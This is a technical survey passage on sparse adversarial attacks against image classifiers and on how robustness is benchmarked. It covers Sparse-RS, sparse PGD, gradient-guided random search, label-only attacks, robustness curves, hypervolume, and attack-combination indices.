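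They compared Sparse-RS with two attacks introduced in Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019). PGD₀ takes a gradient step and then projects the result back to k changed pixels. CornerSearch, which needs no gradients, first tries all eight extreme colours on each pixel separately, then combines changes at random, favouring those that did best alone. On a 224 × 224 image, the first stage takes 401,408 queries.

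The table shows the share of 500 ImageNet pictures that two ordinary networks misclassified after an attack on 50 pixels, a thousandth of each image. This share includes pictures the networks misclassified before the attack.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD₀, with gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD₀, with gradients estimated from 10,000 queries | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| CornerSearch, 600,000 queries, 100 pictures | 82.0% | 72.0% |
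| Sparse-RS, 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries for untargeted attacks on VGG-16 and 150 on ResNet-50. Its targeted attacks needed far more, with medians of 4,914 and 6,960, even though they could change 150 pixels. They succeeded on 98.2% and 95.6% of pictures, compared with 62.8% and 67.8% for PGD₀, which uses gradients. When the limit was 150 colour channels instead of pixels, however, the gradient attack PDPGD did better than Sparse-RS, by 2 percentage points on VGG-16 and 14 on ResNet-50.

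### Sparse PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

PGD₀ was a weak gradient attack, and Zhong and Liu (2024) introduced a stronger one in *Sparse-PGD*. Like SAPF, it multiplies a list of colour changes by a mask of zeros and ones, and it updates the two separately. It moves each colour change a fixed step in the direction given by the gradient, staying within the valid pixel range. To update the mask, it gives every pixel a score, which rises if, according to the gradient, including the pixel's planned change would increase the loss. The k pixels with the highest scores form the mask.

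Suppose k is 2 and four pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The mask then selects the first and third. Raising the last score to 0.6 doesn't change the mask, because 0.6 is still below 0.7, so the search can easily get stuck. If the mask stays the same for three iterations without success, sparse PGD draws new random scores.

One version, called "projected", updates only the colours of selected pixels, while the other, "unprojected", also updates those of pixels it might select later. Neither version is stronger on every model.

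Zhong and Liu combined both versions with Sparse-RS in sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the three attacks one after another, for up to 10,000 iterations each, and gives each attack only the images that the previous ones failed to break. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes the combination as the most powerful sparse attack of its time.

Some models that seemed robust failed against stronger attacks. One CIFAR-10 model trained against PGD₀ classified 90.0% of images correctly without an attack. When Zhong and Liu allowed changes to 20 pixels, its accuracy was 61.1% under PGD₀ but 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack.

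Sparse PGD does much better than Sparse-RS when limited to few iterations. Zhong and Liu could therefore use it for adversarial training, which has to attack every training image repeatedly. They trained one model with sAT and another with sTRADES, a variant that also balances robustness against accuracy on clean images, using 20 iterations per attack for both.

### Why gradients mislead on sparsely trained models

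Sparse PGD is also the attack that fails badly on these two models. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) tested both models with a limit of 20 pixels. Sparse PGD left 75.0% to 75.4% of all test images correctly classified on the sAT model and 80.5% to 84.0% on the sTRADES model, depending on the version of the attack. Sparse-RS left only 35.2% and 61.4%. Zhong and Liu had already found almost the same gap.

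A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a pixel in this test can go from black to white. In a made-up example, changing a pixel by v changes the correct class's lead by −0.5v + 0.8v². The gradient at zero predicts that a change of 1 will lower the lead by 0.5, but the full change raises it by 0.3. A change of 0.1 lowers it by 0.042. More generally, the error in the prediction can grow with the square of the change.

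To measure this on real networks, the researchers stopped searches partway and tried every possible one-pixel addition. The predicted and actual rankings were negatively correlated on the sAT and sTRADES models (−0.24 and −0.17), so pixels with high gradient rankings tended to be worse choices than those with low rankings. The ranking of pixels to remove was also reversed. The recommended extreme colour was the best of the eight in 13% and 11% of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

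Both models were trained against sparse PGD. This training rewards any defence that defeats the attack, including misleading gradients, which is probably why the rankings are reversed. But it also made the models harder to break with other attacks. On the nine other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in the study, Sparse-RS left only 5.8% to 18.2% of images correctly classified.

A misleading gradient does so much damage because sparse PGD accepts every step, even one that makes the attack worse. The researchers give the example of a simplified image with 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful. The attacker can change 20 pixels and succeeds if at least ten of those are helpful. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every step, it succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

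### Gradient-guided Random Search

The same researchers built Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses gradients to suggest swaps but checks each one with a query. It starts with k random pixels and then repeats these steps:

1. For every unchanged pixel, predict how far its best extreme colour would lower the correct class's lead. For every changed pixel, predict how much the attack would lose by restoring it.
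2. Draw some pixels to add, loosely favouring the largest predicted gains, and the same number to remove, strongly favouring the smallest predicted losses.
3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient recommends.
4. Query the model, and keep the swap only if the correct class's lead falls.
5. Until a swap succeeds, avoid proposing the same pixels again, unless too few others remain.

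A temperature T sets how "loosely" or "strongly" step 2 favours high-scoring pixels. The probability of drawing a pixel is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations its score is above the average. With T = 4, a pixel four standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. With T = 1, it is 55 times as likely. GRS uses T = 4 when adding pixels and T = 1 when removing them.

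This choice makes sense because the gradient's predictions were much better for removal than for adding. On the four adversarially trained ImageNet models, their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removal and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding. According to the gradient, the top 0.1% of candidates for adding should have lowered the lead by 0.07 to 0.08 each on two of these models, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

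These are the shares of images still classified correctly after 10,000 steps, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The sparse PGD column shows the better of its two versions. XCiT is a vision transformer.

| Model | k | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
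| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT trained against l∞ | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Across 18 main settings, GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight, significantly weaker in one and about equal in nine. σ-zero left 78.4% of images unbroken on the sAT model and 85.8% on the sTRADES model, so the problem isn't specific to sparse PGD. On most other models σ-zero is at a disadvantage in this test, because it minimises the number of changed colour channels and does not aim for a fixed number of pixels.

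Checking each swap before accepting it made by far the largest difference. When GRS accepted every proposal on the sTRADES model, it left 87.2% of images unbroken, compared with 58.0% when it checked them. Both versions used the same kind of gradient-led proposals, so how GRS accepts proposals matters more than where they come from.

The comparison with Sparse-RS is less even than it looks in the table, because each GRS step needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two queries, 10,000 GRS steps take as much as 30,000 queries, three times what Sparse-RS received. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 queries, so part of GRS's 3.4-point lead on sTRADES may come from the extra computation. Its 13.9-point lead on XCiT is harder to explain this way, because sparse PGD also beat Sparse-RS there by almost ten points.

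The reported running times also overstate GRS's advantage. GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 527 to 699 for the three members of sparse-AutoAttack. But the researchers timed each member on every image, whereas sparse-AutoAttack normally skips images it has already broken.

### Searching with only the predicted label

GRS needs gradients and Sparse-RS needs class scores, but SparseEvo needs only the predicted label. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) introduced SparseEvo in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*. The attack starts from an image that already fools the model, such as a picture of the target class, and restores as much of the original image as possible.

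SparseEvo uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a mask of ones and zeros, where 1 keeps the value from the starting image and 0 restores the original. The mask should have few ones and produce an image that still fools the model. If the original is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the starting image is (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), the mask (1, 0, 0) gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.9). The abstract describes the attack as competitive with white-box attacks on ImageNet even with a limited query budget.

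Restoring a value reduces both l0 and l2, so the two norms don't conflict during this search. But SparseEvo cannot make the remaining changes smaller, or enlarge one to make another unnecessary. The size of each change depends on the starting image.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, published a successor in November. Their attack tests small groups of changed values, restoring a group if the image still fools the model without it. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning as the attacks proceed, chooses the group size and one of three rules for which groups to test first:

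- those with the smallest changes
- random groups, starting with the largest average change
- those with the best record in earlier tests

Successfully restored values leave the search permanently, so any earlier tests of the remaining values must have failed. The third rule therefore amounts to testing the values that have failed least often. Like GRS's rule against repeated proposals, it spreads the tests over more of the image.

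After each decision, the attack regroups the remaining values. By default, each group holds about 0.2% of them, which is seven values when all 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image differ from the original and one when 400 are left.

The table compares success rates at a given limit on the share of changed colour values.

| Test | Limit | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 0.5% | 20,000 | 29.0% | 75.5% |
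| ImageNet vision transformer, targeted | 0.5% | 20,000 | 15.5% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet vision transformer, untargeted | 0.5% | 2,000 | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 5% | 1,000 | 90.0% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 5% | 2,000 | 95.0% | 99.0% |

RLGPA did better than SparseEvo at the larger query budgets, but SparseEvo did better in two of the comparisons at smaller budgets. σ-zero, which uses gradients, still finds sparser perturbations than RLGPA, but PGD₀, which also uses gradients, does not. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, RLGPA changed a median of 0.34% of colour values after 20,000 queries, compared with 0.09% for σ-zero and 0.37% for PGD₀.

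Reinforcement learning added little measurable benefit to the attack. On 100 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, the full method changed a median of 24.5 values. A version that always used the third rule with the default group size changed 25.5, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). Without regrouping, the median was 128. Most of the improvement over SparseEvo therefore probably comes from regrouping and a sensible order of tests.

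### What a limit on each change costs

Sparse-RS and GRS use extreme colours, and neither sparse PGD nor SparseEvo rewards a smaller change to a pixel. If the original pixels are mid-grey, setting all three channels of 20 pixels to an extreme gives a perturbation with an l2 size of 3.9. The l2-trained models in the GRS tests had trained against perturbations with an l2 size of at most 0.5. The success rates of these attacks therefore can't be compared directly with those of attacks that minimise both norms. Sparse-RS stops at its first success, while SA-MOO would use its remaining queries to shrink the perturbation.

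Croce and Hein added a second constraint to CornerSearch and PGD₀, which limits how much each colour channel of a pixel can change. One version uses the same limit for every channel. The other adapts the limit to the surrounding pixels, because a small change is easy to see in a clear sky and hard to see in grass. For each channel, it measures the variation among neighbouring pixels horizontally and vertically, and σ is the square root of the smaller value. The channel can change by up to κσ times its original value, where κ is a constant.

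If the horizontal variation is 0.09 and the vertical variation is 0.04, σ is 0.2. With κ = 0.8, a channel at 0.5 can change by up to 0.08. If either variation is zero, as along a perfectly vertical edge, the channel can't change at all. The channels of a pixel also change together, so its brightness changes more than its hue.

On one example picture, the attack without a cap changed 0.04% of pixels, while both capped versions changed 2.7%. The uniform cap still left visible marks, but the adaptive one did not. Requiring changes to be both sparse and imperceptible also lowered success to 50–70% on ordinary models.

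Croce and Hein don't give the l2 size for that picture. With 68 times as many pixels changed, the l2 size falls only if the typical change per pixel shrinks by a factor of more than about eight (√68 ≈ 8.2). Capping the change to each pixel therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller l2 size.

Zhong and Liu varied the cap in a related test. Their attack could change only pixels within a fixed shape, much like a watermark. These are the shares of images that an ordinary ImageNet-100 network still classified correctly under sparse-AutoAttack:

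| Largest change per channel (of 255 levels) | Circle, 208 pixels | Letter "A", 1,747 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| 32 | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 8.8% | 0.6% |

When the attack could change 200 pixels anywhere in the image, with no cap on the size of the change, no images were still classified correctly. The circle is weaker partly because its shape is fixed, but tightening the cap from 64 levels to 8 also raised the share of images still classified correctly fivefold.

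The table also shows that l0 and l2 can conflict strongly. At a cap of 64, the circle's l2 size can reach 6.3. The letter at a cap of 8 can reach only 2.3, yet it fooled the network on more images, using over eight times as many pixels.

Some attacks limit both the number of pixels changed and the size of each change from the start. *SAIF*, by Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), optimises the pixel positions and the sizes of the changes together. GRS could also enforce both limits if it replaced the extreme colours with the largest changes that the cap allows. This should also make its predictions more reliable, because halving a change halves the predicted gain but quarters the limit on the prediction error. In the watermark tests, the projected version of sparse PGD did beat Sparse-RS at every cap, although its lead did not consistently grow as the cap tightened.

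## Judging a model by its whole trade-off curve

Most tests of sparse attacks set one limit, such as 20 changed pixels, and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. A robustness curve gives that share for every limit. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing measurements at a single perturbation size with these curves, because the result can depend heavily on the size chosen.

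### Two curves that cross

Suppose two models classify five images correctly, and these are the sizes of the smallest adversarial perturbations:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

If the attacker's limit is 0.3, model A classifies all five images correctly and model B only three. At 0.75, model A gets none right and model B still gets three. Which model ranks first in a benchmark therefore depends on the limit used.

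The last column is also the area under each robustness curve. Each image contributes a fifth of the curve's height until the limit reaches the size of its smallest adversarial perturbation, so the areas add up to the average of those sizes. (An image that the model misclassifies without any attack counts as zero.)

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such reversals in published CIFAR-10 models. These are the shares of images that models from four training methods classified correctly under l∞ attacks:

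| Training method | Limit 1/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest perturbation limit and last at the largest, and all three limits are within the usual range for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two non-overlapping sets of limits, there can be data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every limit in the first set and the other does better at every limit in the second. They checked 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported results for only one limit.

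### Hypervolume

Comparing two Pareto fronts is similarly difficult because each front is a set of points. A common solution is to calculate each front's hypervolume, which *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines as the size of the region that the points dominate, up to a chosen reference point. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

Take the earlier made-up front with (l0, l2) values (1, 1.0), (2, 0.9) and (3, 0.2), and put the reference point at (4, 1.2), which is worse than all three points on both objectives. Each point dominates the rectangle between itself and the reference point. The rectangles overlap, so it is easiest to cut the region into strips:

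| Range of l0 | Best l2 available | Height up to 1.2 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The hypervolume is 1.5. Without the middle point, the second strip would have a height of 0.2, so that point contributes 0.1.

If every point of one front is dominated by some point of another, the dominating front has the larger hypervolume. In other cases, the ranking can depend on the reference point, and *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that hypervolumes can be very sensitive to it. With the reference point at (4, 1.2), the one-pixel attack alone has a hypervolume of 0.6 and the three-pixel attack alone has 1.0. Moving the reference point to (4, 2) changes these to 3.0 and 1.8, which reverses the order.

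### Adversarial hypervolume

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) uses hypervolume to measure a model's robustness. The front describes the trade-off between perturbation size and the model's confidence. Even the failed attacks on this front show how quickly the model loses confidence in the correct class.

Guo and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, and set it to zero when the model is wrong. They divide the largest permitted perturbation size into ten equal steps and run a gradient attack at each one, recording the lowest confidence it reaches. They then multiply the width of each step by the confidence at its upper end and add the results to get an area, the adversarial hypervolume. With three steps and confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the hypervolume is 0.3, the average of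 the three. Finally, they average the hypervolume over all images.

The reference point is (0, 0), opposite the usual one, so a larger area means a more robust model. Measuring only at the ends of the steps slightly underestimates the area under the front. The maximum error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, and it was negligible in testing with more than ten steps.

Adversarial hypervolume combines robustness with confidence, which can be misleading. Suppose two models make their first error at half the largest permitted perturbation size. If one model's confidence stays at 0.9 up to that size and the other's stays at 0.3, their hypervolumes are 0.45 and 0.15, although their robustness curves are identical.

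Something similar seems to have happened in the experiments. These are results for CIFAR-10 models under l∞ attacks of up to 8/255:

| Model | Correct at 8/255 | Adversarial hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Guo and colleagues' training | 54.7% | 0.462 |
| The same without synthetic training images | 40.8% | 0.563 |
| ResNet-18 (Rade) | 57.7% | 0.364 |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Sehwag) | 61.8% | 0.499 |
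| WideResNet-28-10 (Wang) | 72.4% | 0.429 |

Removing the synthetic images made the first model misclassify many more attacked images but raised its hypervolume. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model became overconfident, and recommend reporting accuracy alongside hypervolume. The model with the highest accuracy under attack has only the fourth-highest hypervolume in the table.

They also argue that the measure reveals small benefits from weak defences. But compressing images as JPEGs before classification reduced an undefended model's hypervolume from 0.061 to 0.0001, while raising its accuracy under attack from 0% to 3.2%.

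Guo and colleagues' ImageNet accuracies look too high. They report that, at a limit of 4/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 27.0% of images correctly, and two adversarially trained ones (Wong and Engstrom) scored 49.6% and 58.8%. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, the evaluation described below, what appear to be the same two trained models scored only 27.7% and 32.2% at that limit. Guo and colleagues' printed algorithm runs every attack at a tenth of the maximum size, instead of increasing the size at each step. This may be only a misprint, but the same mistake in their ImageNet code would explain the high accuracies.

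Replacing confidence with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error turns the adversarial hypervolume into the area under the robustness curve. That area doesn't reward overconfidence, and one minimum-norm attack per image is enough to estimate it.

### Scoring an attack against the best of a pool

The accuracy of an estimated robustness curve depends on the attack used to produce it. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues therefore measure how close each attack comes to the best result from a pool of attacks. For every image, they take the smallest adversarial perturbation that any attack in the pool found. The robustness curve for these perturbations is called the attack frontier.

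Suppose two attacks find perturbations of these sizes on four images, all of which the model originally classifies correctly:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Attack Optimality Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 89% |
| Attack Q | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 78% |
| Attack frontier | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 100% |

The index is the area above an attack's curve divided by the area above the frontier, both measured inside a rectangle as high as the model's accuracy without an attack (here 1) and as wide as the size at which the frontier reaches zero (here 0.7). The area under the frontier is the average of its four sizes, 0.475, which leaves 0.225 above it. Attack P's sizes, capped at 0.7, average 0.5, which leaves 0.2 above its curve. Its index is therefore 0.2 divided by 0.225, or 89%. The division also allows comparisons between models. *Evaluating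 the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) notes that the raw areas aren't comparable when models have different accuracies on unattacked images.

A single very robust image can change the index considerably. Suppose both attacks need a perturbation of size 5 on a fifth image. This widens the rectangle to 5 and raises the indices to 97.8% for P and 98.3% for Q. The order also reverses, because the cap no longer reduces P's poor result of 1.0 on the fourth image. An index of 98% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are only 2% too large.

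AttackBench covers 20 attacks and nine models and allows each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It saves the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, since many programs return only the last one. For norm-limited attacks, it searches for the smallest limit at which they succeed.

σ-zero was the best l0 attack, with an average index of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. FMN came second on CIFAR-10 with 85.3%, and PGD₀ reached 66.7%. No attack reached 100% for any norm, so a combination of attacks should give a better estimate than any one of them.

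Implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. APGD, a norm-limited gradient attack that adapts its step size, had an l1 index of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original version and 26% in another library. The other library's version ran five random starts instead of one and used up its budget before trying smaller norm limits.

### Dividing queries among attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build on this index to choose a combination of attacks for a fixed number of queries, counting both forward and backward passes. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, though not all of them handle every norm. One is a new version of APGD that shrinks its perturbation limit after a success and enlarges it after a failure during the run. Each attack can aim at any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most can restart from five random points.

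The researchers first ran everything on 17 models for up to 1,000 queries per attack and image, recording the best perturbation size after every ten queries. They could then calculate the result of any division of queries without running the attacks again. A greedy algorithm chooses the division:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allocation to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
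3. Calculate how much each change would raise the average Attack Optimality Index of the combination, and divide this by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the highest gain per query.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or no change helps.

For example, 100 more queries that raise the index by 0.8 points yield a larger gain per query than 400 that raise it by 2. The algorithm can also give an attack 400 queries at once, so it can still select one that needs that many before it helps.

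The allocations for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries are nested, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later. For l0, σ-zero and its variants receive 8,500 of the 12,000 queries. FMN and its restarts receive only 300, although FMN was the second-best single l0 attack in AttackBench. An attack improves a combination only on the images where it beats the others.

### Results on 13 held-out defences

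Scionis and colleagues tested the combinations on 13 adversarially trained models that they hadn't used to choose the allocations, with 1,000 images per model. They compared them with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks behind the rankings on RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard. The table shows on how many of the 13 models the new combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Index, 4,000 queries | Index, 8,000 | Index, 12,000 | Accuracy at the standard limit, 12,000 |
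|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| l2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| l∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The clearest improvement was for l2. At the standard limits, the 12,000-query combination reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%. For l∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard limits, by an average of 0.2 points.

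The comparison of whole curves needs some caution because AutoAttack tests only one perturbation limit at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits per model and connected the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below a line, the line makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The pool that defines the attack frontier also excludes AutoAttack.

One run of AutoAttack took between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on these models, depending mainly on how many images it broke early, so ten runs can take far more than 12,000 queries. AutoAttack therefore takes fewer queries to test a fragile model at one perturbation limit, while the new combinations are better suited to estimating a whole curve.

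AutoAttack has no l0 version, so Scionis and colleagues could compare their l0 combination only with the full pool. On the held-out models, the combination's index was between 92.5% and 99.4% with 4,000 queries and between 98.1% and 99.8% with 12,000.

A model that Zhong and Liu trained against sparse attacks had the lowest l0 index in both cases. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, which can be misleading on such models. In the 20-pixel test described earlier, random search broke far more images than σ-zero. An index of 98.1% means the combination nearly matches the pool, but both may miss the same perturbations. Adding Sparse-RS to the pool would help check for this, and Scionis and colleagues say their method can include black-box attacks.

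### Ranking the defences

The Defense Optimality Index reverses the idea behind the attack frontier. For each image, it takes the size of the smallest perturbation found against each model and keeps the largest. The sizes kept across all images form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that matches the most robust real model on each image. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier.

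For models A and B from the first example, the defence frontier has sizes 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.72. Model A's index is 0.56 divided by 0.72, or 78%, and model B's is 83%. Model B ranks higher, although an attacker with a limit of 0.2 can fool it on two of the five images.

The index doesn't require a single limit, but it still involves a choice about which sizes matter, because it gives equal weight to every size up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero. Those sizes include changes that may be obvious to a person. An evaluator who knows that attackers can't exceed 0.3 should prefer model A. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes the related criticism that standard tests measure average robustness and don't identify the inputs that are easiest to attack.

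When Scionis and colleagues reranked the models at ten different l2 limits, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. With l∞ limits, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. At the standard l2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one model trained against l∞ attacks was 71.1% accurate, compared with 58.9% for a model trained against three norms. Their curves cross at a larger limit, and the model trained against three norms has a slightly higher index over the whole range, 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

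Such reversals beyond the standard limit were less common for l∞, where the researchers found only one. The shifts in rank also include those at very small and very large limits, so they don't show that rankings near the standard limit are unreliable.

Changing the norm made a larger difference. These are the ranks of five CIFAR-10 models out of 20:

| Model | Trained against | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
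|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong (sTRADES) | l0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Jiang | l1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade | l2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Gowal | l∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The sparsely trained model's first place for l0 is probably correct, because Zhong and Liu's models were also much harder to break than the others with random search. But its score of 72.2% may be too high if the gradient attacks missed many perturbations. Their other sparsely trained model fell from third to fourth place for l0 when the budget rose from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, which also suggests that 4,000 weren't enough.

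### How far the true curve may lie below

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at a given perturbation size, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust. The empirical curve is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and more attacks can only lower it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the corresponding lower bound, which is the share of inputs for which a verification method can prove that no adversarial perturbation exists within the size limit.

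Scionis and colleagues use this one-sidedness to save queries. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new model can't close the gap. They conclude that an evaluator can reject the new model at once. Rejecting it is safe only if the older model's measured curve is close to its true curve, since an attack outside the pool might lower the measured curve much further.

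On small networks, a pool of attacks can come close to the true minimum perturbation. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared six attacks and random noise with an exact solver, using the l∞ norm. The smallest perturbations from the pool were on average 4.1% larger than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. However, the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the researchers excluded the 12% to 16% of cases in which the solver didn't find a proven minimum, which may also have been harder for the attacks.

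For l0, exact verification has to consider every set of pixels the attacker might change. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking each set separately by proving that large groups of sets are safe and splitting a group only when the proof fails. With up to five changed pixels, it verified about 87% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 86% on convolutional ones. Five pixels is still far below the 20 used in the usual CIFAR-10 tests.

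### Two norms at once

Separate l0 and l2 curves don't show which combinations of the two an attacker can achieve. Consider two linear models, one with the familiar weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and the other with weights (4, 3, 0, 0). To fool either, the attacker must shift the score by 5. These are the smallest possible l2 sizes:

| Entries the attacker may change | Weights (4, 2, 2, 1) | Weights (4, 3, 0, 0) |
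|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.118 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.021 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Testing each norm separately can't distinguish the models. For both, the minimum needed for misclassification is 1 in l0, 1.25 in l1 and 1.0 in l2. But an attacker who can change at most two entries, with an l2 limit of 1.05, can fool the second model and not the first.

Showing this difference over many images requires a surface instead of a curve. The surface gives the share of images classified correctly under each pair of l0 and l2 limits. An evaluator could estimate it by running a minimum-norm l2 attack under several limits on the number of changed pixels. A rougher method that needs less computation would be to save both norms of every successful perturbation the pool finds. For each image, the evaluator could then keep only the non-dominated perturbations as an approximate front.

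Guo and colleagues suggest a three-objective adversarial hypervolume for sparse attacks but leave it to future work. Reducing the resulting front to one number would again require a reference point or a scale for each axis, and that choice would determine how many extra pixels count as much as a given increase in l2 size.
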